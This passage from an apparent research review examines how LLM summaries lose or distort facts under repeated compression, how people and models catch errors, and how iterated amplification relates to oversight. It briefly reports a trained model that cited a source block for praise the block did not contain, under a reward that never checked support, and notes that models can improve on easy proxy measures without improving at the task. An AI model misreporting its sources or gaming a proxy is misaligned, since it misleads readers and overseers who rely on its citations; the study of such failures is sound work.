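All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent did after four. Liu then changed one thing at a time to find out why. Giving each new agent the complete record of earlier lives removed the loss, so switching agents did not itself cause it.

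In the most useful variation, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the record of every earlier life. In the ten games where a model had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. The notes from the strongest version of this setup contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain. Reading the full record recovered most of the loss for the two stronger of the three models Liu analyzed this way.

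This comparison is the clearest evidence that compressing repeatedly does more harm than compressing once. Both kinds of note had the same length limit and readers, but one writer worked from the original record and the other from a summary of it.

Liu attributes the loss to rules that only become visible across several lives. For example, an agent sees a lamp blink, doesn't know what it means, and leaves it out of the note. Two lives later, another agent sees something that would have explained it, but the earlier observation is gone. The glove in the story of Ines disappears in the same way. Consistent with this, models lost the most in games that they could work out only after more than two lives. They lost little in games that they could work out sooner or not at all. Telling the writers to record evidence or to keep a structured list of open questions made little difference.

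A novel is easier in one respect, since it states most of its important facts outright. The results probably apply best to clues, slowly developing themes and anything else a reader has to piece together. Repeated compression may do much less damage to a plain fact such as a character's death.

### Is it better to summarize less often?

If every compaction does some harm, an agent that compacts less often should do better. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that compacted their history at three lengths, on coding problems and difficult web searches. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with ordinary compaction.

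| Task | Model | Most frequent compaction | Middle | Least frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.4 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Coding | Seed-OSS-36B | 29.6 | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| Web search | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3 | 52.7 | 55.3 |
| Web search | Seed-OSS-36B | 46.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

There is no consistent pattern. On coding, Seed-OSS did much better with fewer compactions, but Qwen did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which frequent summaries create more chances to lose information, while long histories make the model less accurate even when they contain everything it needs.

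Book summarization has a similar trade-off. Using longer chunks or merging more summaries at once can reduce the number of merge levels, but it makes each call's input longer. Claude 2's incremental summaries became far more coherent with longer chunks, so the trade-off can be well worth it, though it may not be for a model that handles long inputs badly.

Missing details accounted for about 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found. In one web search, the agent had three candidate answers and had partly confirmed the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, so the agent investigated those and never returned to Tom. In a coding task, a summary turned an instruction to remove a function from one file into an instruction to remove it everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

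Errors like these don't cancel out over time. Once the summary replaces the history, everything the agent does is consistent with the summary, so nothing looks wrong. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, delays the replacement by letting the agent continue from its full history for a few more steps while another model call writes the summary. A model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans those steps relied on, and repairs it if any are missing.

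The check rejected only 5% to 9% of summaries in coding tasks and 1% to 4% in web searches, but the agents' task completion rates rose in every setting, by up to 8.8 percentage points. In a coding test with Qwen, letting the agent continue during compaction brought almost no improvement without the check. A small number of bad summaries therefore seems to cause much of the harm, which is another reason to doubt that every rewriting causes the same small loss.

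A merge step isn't followed by an action that could reveal errors in its summary. A basic merge also can't return to the book, whereas an agent may be able to repeat a search or reopen a file.

### Has anyone varied depth alone on whole books?

None of the main studies of merged book summaries has tested whether errors accumulate as the tree gets deeper. Tree depth hardly varied in the studies by OpenAI and by Metropolitansky and Larson. Chang and colleagues came closest by changing Claude 2's chunk length, but they measured only coherence.

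Comparing two ordinary trees of different depths can't isolate the effect of depth, because something else always changes too. If the number of leaves is fixed, adding levels means each merge combines fewer summaries, which is probably easier. If the number of summaries per merge is fixed, adding levels requires more leaves, and so a longer book or shorter chunks.

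## Can a person or a model catch the errors?

People and models both catch some false claims in a summary and miss many others. The best checker Kim and colleagues tested in 2024, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, caught 41 of 69 false claims. People who know a book are very good at judging one clear claim about it, but even careful readers overlook errors when checking a whole summary. In a test from August 2026, the best single model told accurate summaries from inaccurate ones about 83% of the time.

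### Why is a false claim hard to refute?

A reader can often confirm a true claim from one passage but may need the whole book to refute a false one. For example, to reject the claim that Athena's mother confronts June over the stolen manuscript, a reader has to know that no such scene appears anywhere in the novel. For about a fifth of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the annotator objected only that nothing in the book supported the claim, which no quotation can prove.

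Readers can detect other false claims only by combining distant passages. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of 67 books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book someone would need to tell which claim was true. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of these pairs, and a single longer passage was enough for 40%. The other 48% required reasoning over the whole book.

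People who had read the books found this easy. When new readers judged 152 of the claims, they agreed with the original label on 148. Models from 2024 did much worse. GPT-4o scored highest, labeling both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The commercial models averaged 60% on pairs that could be checked against a sentence or two of the book and 42% on pairs that required the whole book.

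The readers' 97% accuracy applies to clear-cut claims, because Karpinska and colleagues reviewed every pair of claims and resolved any that seemed subjective. Errors in real summaries are often less clear.

An omission is even harder to catch, because it gives a checker no claim to test. If a summary of Ines's story never mentions the glove, every sentence in it could still be true. The tests below don't measure whether a checker can find omissions.

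### How well did models check claims in 2024?

Kim and colleagues wanted an automatic rater that could replace their annotators, who had cost $40 per summary. They chose seven of their 26 books, each under 125,000 tokens, and kept the 723 claims that the annotators had labeled either faithful (654) or unfaithful (69). They left out partly supported claims because they considered them too subjective.

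Each prompt contained one claim and some evidence, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The evidence was one of the following:

- nothing at all
- the quotations that the annotators had chosen
- the five passages, of up to 256 tokens each, that best matched the wording of the claim according to a search program, BM25
- the entire book

Accuracy is a misleading score here because true claims outnumber false ones by more than nine to one. A checker that accepted every claim would be right more than 90% of the time without catching any errors. Kim and colleagues therefore report separate F1 scores for true and false claims.

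For false claims, F1 combines two quantities. Precision (*P*) is the share of rejected claims that really are false, and recall (*R*) is the share of false claims that the checker rejects. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which is low if either of them is low. Claude 3 Opus rejected 72 claims, and 41 of them were false. Its precision was 41/72, or 0.57, its recall was 41/69, or 0.59, and its F1 was 0.58.

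| Evidence | Model | F1, false claims | F1, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| Annotators' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 | 0.675 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 | 0.779 |
| Entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 | 0.932 |
| Entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 | 0.955 |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that a model can catch errors. A model that accepted every claim would score 0.950 on true claims, and Claude's 0.955 is barely higher. A model that rejected every claim would score 0.174 on false claims, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo scored without evidence.

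The annotators' own quotations helped GPT-4 Turbo little. With them as evidence, it caught most of the false claims for each of the seven books but also rejected a third to two thirds of the true ones. The quotations were often short and full of pronouns, so a model that hadn't read the book couldn't tell who "she" was. Only a little over half of the annotators' explanations came with quotations that covered every part of the argument.

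Giving the model the whole book avoids having to choose evidence, but it was expensive. The Claude run cost about $1,070, or roughly $1.50 per claim, compared with about $1.65 per claim for the annotators.

Of the 28 false claims Claude missed, 21 (75%) required indirect reasoning, such as combining several parts of the book, compared with 63% of all the false claims in the seven books. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, though it fits the results of Karpinska and colleagues.

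Claude also rejected 31 claims that the annotators had accepted. These count as false alarms, but some may be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

### Do careful readers find every error?

People miss errors even when the text takes only a few minutes to read. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging under 800 words, and had language models write three summaries of each. Different groups of people then checked the same 96 summaries.

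In a first trial, the share of summaries accepted as faithful depended heavily on who checked them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, accepted 97%, workers from Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%.

Subbiah and colleagues then compared three more careful methods. In the first, three Upwork workers judged every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and resolved their disagreements by discussion. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other Upwork workers considered each one before judging the summary.

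After reviewing the results and combining them, the researchers counted 60 unfaithful summaries. The table shows how many of the 60 each method found.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|
| Workers judging each sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers judging whole summaries | 43 | 4 |
| Workers with GPT-4's list | 50 | 6 |

With the first method alone, 63.5% of the summaries would have counted as faithful, compared with 37.5% under the combined labels. GPT-4's list helped people find the most errors, but it also led them to reject about 15 summaries that the researchers considered accurate.

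Some of the missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, says her heart is his, then kills her and carves it out. A model summarized this as a story about someone who dreams of finding love, and the workers who judged each sentence missed the error. Other errors are much smaller. In one summary, a man rejects a woman and insults her, but in the story his husband insults her. Only the workers with GPT-4's list caught that error.

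Annotators can agree closely and still miss errors, because people who overlook the same detail also agree with each other. The workers who judged each sentence had an agreement of 0.85 out of 1, but together they missed 25 of the 60 bad summaries. So the 91% agreement between two readers in the study by Kim and colleagues is good evidence that their labels weren't arbitrary, but not that the readers found every error.

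Missing labels can also make a model look as good as an expert. Subbiah and colleagues scored each checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accurate summaries it accepts and the share of inaccurate ones it rejects. Against the sentence-by-sentence labels, checking each claim with GPT-4 scored 67% and the researchers scored 69%. Against the combined labels, GPT-4 scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The researchers had an unfair advantage in the second comparison, because the combined labels include every error they reported. Still, the near tie in the first comparison has more to do with errors missing from the labels than with GPT-4's ability.

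These figures don't apply directly to books. Here, one wrong detail makes a whole summary unfaithful, whereas Kim and colleagues counted single claims, and their annotators could search the text. But readers have far more to forget in a novel than in an 800-word story, so the 73% of claims that annotators accepted for the models with short chunks is probably somewhat too high.

### How well do newer models detect errors?

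*LongNovel*, from August 2026, has the most recent results. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages from ten Chinese books and from English books in BookSum. The passages are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long, and half of the summaries at each length are inaccurate.

A model made 212 of the summaries by joining and shortening chapter summaries written by people. For another 156, a model rewrote human summaries to introduce a chosen kind of error, such as a wrong name, a reversed order of events or a false cause. The remaining 232 are ordinary summaries by GPT-4o and two open models. Two other models scored these for accuracy, and a third made the final decision.

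The two people who checked part of the test set agreed closely (0.90 out of 1). But their task was easier than the models' because they saw an accurate and an inaccurate summary side by side. Given what Subbiah and colleagues found about short stories, some of the supposedly accurate summaries probably contain errors too.

Each model tested read the passage and one summary, then scored the summary from 0 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as accepting the summary. The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of the models in percent, and guessing would score 50.

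| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training on the task | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

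*LongNovel* describes a general decline as the text gets longer, which is true of most of the models but not of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries, so small differences mean little. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 100,000 tokens runs from 75% to 90%.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek R1 accepted 98% of the accurate summaries but caught only 38% of the inaccurate ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 84% and caught 82%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never produced a valid score at the two longest lengths. It repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given.

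Training on similar examples helped Qwen3-32B a great deal. But the same procedure planted the errors in both the training and test data, so the model may have improved partly by learning to recognize how that procedure alters a summary.

Small changes in the setup could make a checker unreliable. When the prompt put the summary before a 64,000-token passage instead of after it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 40%, worse than guessing.

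DeepSeek V3 also did badly when it checked summaries one short piece at a time. A summary passed only if every piece passed, so one mistaken rejection would fail an accurate summary. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that accepts 95% of accurate pieces would pass an accurate summary of 20 pieces only 36% of the time. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3 passed just 8% of the accurate summaries, even though any piece that failed got a second check against the whole passage.

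Errors in the order or cause of events were the hardest to detect. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Hierarchical merging can introduce these hard-to-detect errors at many points, because each merge step has to arrange and connect events from separate summaries. The claim that grief drove Ines to confess is one such error.

Catching even a numerical error can require reading two passages. In one Chinese novel, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have left for a different war. In the summary, he puts down the rebellion with 70,000. DeepSeek V4 gave the summary a perfect score. The number appears in the novel, so finding it there isn't enough to show that the claim is true.

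### Have models improved since 2024?

Models have very likely become better at catching these errors. The best evidence is a comparison within *LongNovel*, where DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 83% at the longest length and the older DeepSeek V3 scored 67%, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. How far the new results improve on those of Kim and colleagues is unclear, because converting the scores gives opposite answers depending on the direction of the conversion.

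In the 2024 test, Claude 3 Opus caught 59% of the false claims and accepted 95% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's balanced accuracy is modestly higher, at 83%, but its F1 would be well below Claude's on the 2024 claims, at 0.49 against 0.58, if it kept its own rates of catching 82% of false claims and wrongly rejecting 16% of true ones. It would then reject about 57 false claims and 105 true ones.

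Neither conversion makes the comparison fair. A checker that judges a whole summary needs to spot only one of possibly several errors, but it also has many more true statements to misjudge. The labels also differ, because readers of the books judged the 2024 claims, while models wrote or labeled most of the inaccurate summaries in the newer test. Running current models on the 2024 claims would give a clearer answer. None of the models in the table is among the strongest available in October 2026, so today's best checkers may do better.

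As the second conversion shows, even a fairly good checker flags more true claims than false ones when most claims are true. Someone who knows the book still has to tell them apart.

### What can a merge step check?

All of the better checkers could compare the summary with some of the story's text, but a model doing a basic merge has only other summaries. It can notice that they contradict each other or don't belong together, as Claude did with *The Guest*, but it can't detect a false claim that is consistent with everything else in them.

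Two novels about Ines could differ only in the first chunk, where Tomas describes his boat in one and a woman he loves in the other. If the model misreads the first novel, leaf 1 could be word for word the same for both, and Merge A would then receive identical input. Any check that depends only on this input, even one by a more capable model, would have to treat the two novels alike, so it would be wrong about one of them.

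A model can still judge whether a claim is plausible. GPT-4 Turbo had little else to rely on when it judged claims without evidence, and it did no better than if it had rejected every claim. A model merging summaries should do somewhat better, because it has the neighboring summaries as context. But false claims in book summaries are often plausible, for example that a young smuggler is in love or that grief leads someone to confess.

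When two summaries contradict each other, the model is most likely to detect it in the first merge that receives both. If that merge keeps the wrong version and omits the other, the merges above it receive a consistent story with no sign of the conflict.

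## Does access to the book's own text reduce the loss?

Giving merge steps some of the book's text helps a little, provided they keep the summaries as well. When Ou and Lapata added sentences from the book to each merge, one score for the summaries by Llama 3.1 70B rose from 42.2 to 45.6 out of 100. When the merges used only those sentences, the score fell to 23.5. Reading a whole book in one call avoids merging, but results varied among models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo did best with one pass, while Llama 3.1 did better by merging.

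### How source passages get into a merge

Ou and Lapata used 194 books published after 2022 and 151 US federal court cases, all at least 100,000 tokens long. Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, processed the texts in chunks of 8,000 tokens, or about 17 chunks for an average book. Each merge could also take up to 8,000 tokens.

Alongside each chunk's summary, the program kept some of the chunk's original text, roughly as much as a finished summary contains (about 1,200 tokens). Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing it:

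- Extract: a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20 of them.
- Retrieve: the program cuts the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and searches for those that best match the wording of the chunk's summary.
- Cite: the program numbers the passages, and the model has to cite one after every sentence of its summary. The program keeps the passages with the most citations.

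They then used the text in two ways. With replacement, the model merges using only the passages. With support, it gets both the passages and the summaries, and the prompt tells it to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages "for proofreading only."

At each higher level, the program selects again from the passages it has already kept, so only a small sample of the book's own words can reach the top of the tree. If six sets of passages fit into one merge, the 17 sets from an average book shrink to three, and the final merge includes about 3,500 of the book's 133,000 tokens.

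In the story of Ines, support could correct the mistaken claim in leaf 1 that Tomas is in love with a woman. Merge A would be the first call whose input includes both his remark that "she's quick and quiet" and the passage about his fast new boat, so the model could infer that "she" is the boat.

The glove would be harder to preserve. Leaf 2 mentions it, so a search based on that summary would find the right sentence in chunk 2. But merge A leaves the glove out of its summary, which is the query for the next search. The sentence would therefore probably not reach the top call, which can't explain the confession without it.

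### What did the passages improve?

Ou and Lapata scored the summaries with three automatic measures of faithfulness. SummaC and AlignScore compare a summary with the book's text, while PRISMA compares it with an expert's plot summary from the study-guide site SuperSummary. To compute PRISMA, GPT-4o mini splits both summaries into facts and checks them against each other. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary covers. The PRISMA score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in F1.

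The table shows the results for books with the 70B model.

| Method | SummaC | AlignScore | PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 38.4 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Support, extracted | 37.6 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Support, retrieved | 38.7 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Support, cited | 37.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
| Replacement, extracted | 41.6 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Replacement, retrieved | 44.4 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
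| Replacement, cited | 43.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Adding sentences extracted from the source as support during merging raised PRISMA scores by 1.4 to 3.4 points over plain merging, for both models and both kinds of document. Adding retrieved passages raised scores by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Adding passages chosen through citations lowered the score in every case.

For books, the improvement came entirely from recall. With the 70B model, extracted support raised recall from 32.7 to 37.9, while precision fell from 59.4 to 57.2. With the 8B model, recall rose from 27.3 to 30.1 and precision fell from 61.5 to 56.0. The summaries covered more of the plot, but a smaller share of their content matched the expert's account.

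This result is odd because the model was supposed to use the passages only for proofreading, which should remove mistakes without changing the choice of events. The model seems to have taken new material from the passages, and Ou and Lapata noticed that support changed which events one summary included.

The lower precision doesn't prove the summaries contained more false claims, because a true detail counts against a summary if the expert left it out. On the court cases, precision rose slightly with both models.

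It's also unclear whether the benefit comes from the book's original wording. A merge with support has more material to draw on than a plain merge, and Ou and Lapata didn't test whether extra summary text would help as much. If it did, access to the book would explain little of the benefit.

### Why does replacement score so well against the source?

Replacement has the best scores in the table on SummaC and AlignScore and by far the worst on PRISMA. SummaC and AlignScore both measure agreement between pieces of the summary and pieces of the book. This can favor a sentence that stays close to one passage over one that sums up three chapters, which may be just as true without closely matching any single passage. Neither measure penalizes a summary for leaving out the plot.

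One of the test books, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, shows what can result. In the novel, police chief Nash Morgan falls in love with Lina, an insurance investigator, while recovering from a shooting. The summary written from extracted sentences alone opens with how two neighbors got their houses. It mentions a monthly double date and an old contest for homecoming king, and Lina appears only once, in a photo booth.

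The same summary includes the claim that Nash "posed a significant threat to women everywhere," and later lists him with the villain, Duncan Hugo, as a danger to the community. The line probably began as a joke about his looks, which the model presented as fact because it lacked the surrounding scene.

Ou and Lapata found that replacement summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. Original text uses more tokens per event than a summary does, so the same number of tokens covers less of the story. Raising the input limit for each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens helped somewhat. With retrieved passages and the 8B model, it increased PRISMA on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 37.8 that plain merging scored with the original limit.

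### Checking one novel by hand

To see which measures to trust, Ou and Lapata took five summaries of Score's novel, all written by the 70B model, split them into claims, and checked the claims against the book.

| Method | Claims | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, extracted | 33 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 72.7% |
| Merging with citations | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 60.0% |
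| One pass | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 44 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 59.1% |
| Replacement, extracted | 43 | 21 | 10 | 12 | 48.8% |

Extracted support ranks first and extracted replacement last, as on PRISMA, but this comparison uses only one summary per method for a single book. In the supported summary, 24 of 33 claims were correct. If it had been only as accurate as the plain summary, 19 or 20 would have been correct. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

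The supported summary also omits the solution to the novel's central mystery, which is that Tate Dilton, a corrupt police officer, shot Nash. Dilton later helps hold Lina captive in a barn until Nash kills him. The plain merged summary includes all of this, with several mistakes in the details. The supported summary never mentions Dilton, and its only account of these events is that the couple "work together to take down Hugo."

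Vague claims are easier to get right. For example, the supported summary is correct that the couple's relationship "faces tests" as they confront Hugo, but a reader would learn more about how the novel ends from the less accurate summary.

### Does merging amplify false claims?

Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging amplifies false statements. If they are right, plain merging should be less faithful than one-pass summarization with the same model. The next table compares the methods on the two source-based measures and the precision part of PRISMA.

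| Documents | Model | AlignScore, one pass | AlignScore, merging | SummaC, one pass | SummaC, merging | Precision, one pass | Precision, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 8B | 60.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Books | 70B | 57.9 | 57.8 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Court cases | 8B | 79.3 | 72.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 55.1 |
| Court cases | 70B | 77.6 | 76.3 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 46.7 | 57.5 |

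Only the AlignScore results support the warning, and mainly for the smaller model. Merging lowered the 8B model's AlignScore by about five or six points and the 70B model's by at most 1.3. SummaC shows almost no difference, and merging has the higher precision in every row.

Even the AlignScore gap for the 8B model could come partly from rewording. Each merge rewords the text, and a reworded sentence may match the book less closely even if it is still true. But rewording can't explain the whole gap, because the 70B model's summaries were also reworded several times. The data fit the narrower claim that merging may make a weak model somewhat less faithful.

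Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, and the average book in the collection was longer than that, so the one-pass program cut off whatever didn't fit. This should have little effect on SummaC or AlignScore, which only check what a summary contains, but it would lower recall a lot, because the end of a novel usually resolves the plot. The one-pass summary of Score's novel doesn't mention the barn or the rescue, and it ends by describing a plot that "keeps readers guessing until the end." This is consistent with the last chapters having been cut off, though the model may have read them and left those events out.

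### Is it better to read the whole book in one call?

Yuan and colleagues avoided cut-off endings by using the one-pass procedure only on novels under 120,000 tokens. They asked models to write a profile of each novel's main character, covering attributes, relationships, experiences and personality. The two procedures that work in pieces used chunks of 3,000 tokens.

Llama 3 70B then scored each part of the profile from 1 to 5 for agreement with a profile based on SuperSummary's character analysis. In a sample of 50, its scores correlated at 0.75 with human scores. To test whether the profiles were useful, Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo read a profile and answer multiple-choice questions about the character's motives, such as why a woman ends a relationship.

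The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo's profiles of characters from the 47 shorter novels.

| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average | Motive questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 | 56.8% |
| Merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 51.9% |
| Incremental updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 61.1% |

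Reading the whole novel in one pass scored highest on every part of the character profile. Yuan and colleagues point out that information about a character is spread unevenly through a novel, so a model that reads everything at once can better judge what matters. A model summarizing a single chunk has to write something about the character even when the chunk contains little of importance.

Incremental updating did better than merging on events, although its average was lower. Each update includes new text from the book, so the model can correct an earlier claim that the new text contradicts.

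Incremental updating's lead over one pass on the motive questions appears to be only seven answers, since the percentages fit a set of 162 questions. Among the nine models tested with both incremental updating and merging on all 126 novels, incremental updating led to more correct answers for four, merging did for another four, and one tied. The questions also measure the quality of a profile only roughly, since GPT-4 Turbo answered 41% of the full set correctly without any profile and 63% with the expert-based one.

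These results seem to contradict those for Llama 3.1, which scored 42.2 on PRISMA with merging and 35.2 with one pass. The cut-off endings probably explain part of the difference. Chunk size may also contribute, since chunks of 3,000 tokens require many more leaves and merges than chunks of 8,000. A model may also accept a long input without using it well, and then shorter calls can help. In the character study, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. Claude 3 Sonnet's one-pass profiles averaged 3.70, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's merged ones.

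In Liu's experiments with agents, notes based on the full record preserved more than notes based on earlier notes, which also supports going back to the original. Cut-off endings should be rare with current models, although one-pass summaries can still overemphasize the ending. Apart from Ou and Lapata's check of a single novel, no published study seems to have had people check the claims in both one-pass and merged summaries by the same model.

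A full text can also be harder to use than a good summary of it. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, had models answer questions about documents that averaged 15,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first read each document and its question and wrote a summary of about 460 tokens for that question. The table shows the percentage of questions that two other models answered correctly.

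| What the answering model read | Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The document | 72.6 | 89.0 |
| The summary | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| Both | 96.7 | 94.5 |

Adding the document to the summary helped the weaker model and slightly hurt the stronger one. These summaries had big advantages over those in a book tree because their writer had read the entire document and knew the question, so it could often work out the answer and put it in the summary. A merge step for a whole-book summary has no such question to use in deciding what matters.

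### When the model already knows the book

Famous books are an especially poor test of merging. If a merge drops a detail, the model may restore it from its training data at the next level, so a method that loses a lot of information will look better than it is.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, from March 2026, tests how well models can summarize books from memory alone. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 classics in two ways. In one, they received the full text without its title or author and were told not to use what they already knew. In the other, they received only the title and author. For each book, each model wrote five summaries of each kind, which gives 25 pairs to compare.

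A judge model then picked the more complete summary in each pair. A book's score was the number of pairs in which the summary written from memory won, minus the number in which the summary written from the full text won. Most books had negative scores, often below −20, so reading the text usually produced the more complete summary.

Four books were exceptions. For *Ulysses*, summaries written from memory did better than those written from the full text in most comparisons, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* some scores were above 20. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, the result depended on which model wrote the summaries. Gemini did better from memory, with scores from 19 to 25, while GPT-4.1 did better with the full text, with scores from −3 to −25. Gemini's result for *The Divine Comedy* is partly explained by the fact that some of its full-text summaries were incomplete, even though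 the model had room to continue.

The judges had no copy of the book and weren't asked whether the summaries were true, so a summary with an extra, invented scene could win for being more complete. The result also depended on the judge, since GPT-4.1 favored the summaries written from memory more than Gemini did.

The instruction to ignore prior knowledge may not have worked either, because a model given the whole of *Hamlet* can recognize it without a title. The study therefore compares memory alone with reading plus an unknown amount of memory.

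Ou and Lapata reduced this problem by choosing recent books, as did Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues also looked at novels from the previous ten years and found no significant relation between publication year and score. If memory had helped much, the older books should have scored higher.

### Do citations keep a summary faithful?

Citations could make a merged summary much easier to check by letting a reader go straight from a sentence to its source. Ou and Lapata tested a version of merging in which the model cites its input after every sentence but gets no extra passages. For both models and both kinds of document, AlignScore rose by 1.4 to 9.1 points and PRISMA fell by 0.9 to 3.4 points. Having to cite something for every sentence may keep a model close to individual passages and make it less likely to combine several.

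The summary with citations of Score's novel ends on a dinner date, well before the barn and the rescue. Halfway through, it calls the story "a thrilling and romantic ride," which was probably the closing remark of a summary lower in the tree. Yet 60% of its claims were correct, about the same share as in the summaries made by plain merging and in one pass.

Citations in the final summary also point to summaries one level down rather than to the book, because the program removes the old labels and renumbers the summaries at each merge. A reader would have to trace a citation through every level to reach the book's own text. Ou and Lapata report that accurate citation was difficult for their models, though they didn't measure how often the citations were wrong.

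A claim can cite the original text correctly and still be false. Xia and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long documents in three steps. The model lists evidence, labeling each item with the block of text it came from, then summarizes that evidence, and then answers. The full document stays in its context throughout, which is an advantage over a merge step.

One question listed several statements about Han Kang's novel *The Vegetarian* and asked which the document strictly supported. The trained 14-billion-parameter model found a relevant block, which mentions that the book won the International Booker Prize and describes vegetarianism as resistance to a patriarchal society. The model then cited this block as evidence that the prize's judges had called the novel unsettling, subtle and beautiful, but the block contains no such comment. The invented praise went into the summary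 and led the model to the wrong answer, although the model had answered correctly before this training.

The training reward helps explain how this could happen, because no part of it tested whether a cited passage supported the claim it was cited for. The reward was higher when the evidence pointed to real blocks and overlapped with the right passages, when the summary shared wording with a reference summary, and when the final answer was correct.

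The summaries contributed more than the evidence in this system too. When Xia and colleagues stopped the 14B model from using its own evidence list in later steps, its average score on seven tests fell from 32.6 to 28.4. When they did the same with its summary, the score fell to 24.1.

Xia and colleagues recommend stricter checks that each claim follows from the passage it cites, especially for names, numbers, negations and who said what. Such checks should catch the invented praise from the judges. But they might accept the claim that Nash Morgan is a threat to women everywhere if a character in the novel says so as a joke.

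## What do these results show about amplification trees?

These results show what can go wrong when model calls pass summaries up a tree without information about how those summaries will be used. In a full amplification tree, a call answers a specific question, can ask further questions, and may be able to look things up in the source. Book summaries therefore can't show how well such a tree would work, but some of their errors would be just as hard to catch in one.

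### Iterated amplification and HCH

People often train AI systems by judging their work, which gets hard when the work is very long or specialized. Wu and colleagues give the example of a summary of an entire field of research. If trainers instead measure something easier, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, the model might improve on that measure without getting better at the task.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's book summarizer, proposed an approach called iterated amplification:

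1. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which copies of the current model answer.
2. Researchers train a new model to give the person's final answers directly, without the help of the copies. The name for this step is distillation.
3. The person works with copies of the new model, which can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions, and the first model is as good as one person working alone. With perfect training, one round would produce a model as good as a person with ten assistants. Six rounds would produce a model as good as a tree of 1,111,111 people, each handling only one question and at most ten answers.

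Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH." In this thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Its answers are what a copy of Hugh would say after consulting further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses it as an upper bound on what the training procedure could achieve with a human overseer. Christiano considered HCH the best available definition of a person's "enlightened judgment," though he acknowledged it had plenty of problems.

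The hope is that people can trust the answer at the top because every step below it was small enough for someone to check.

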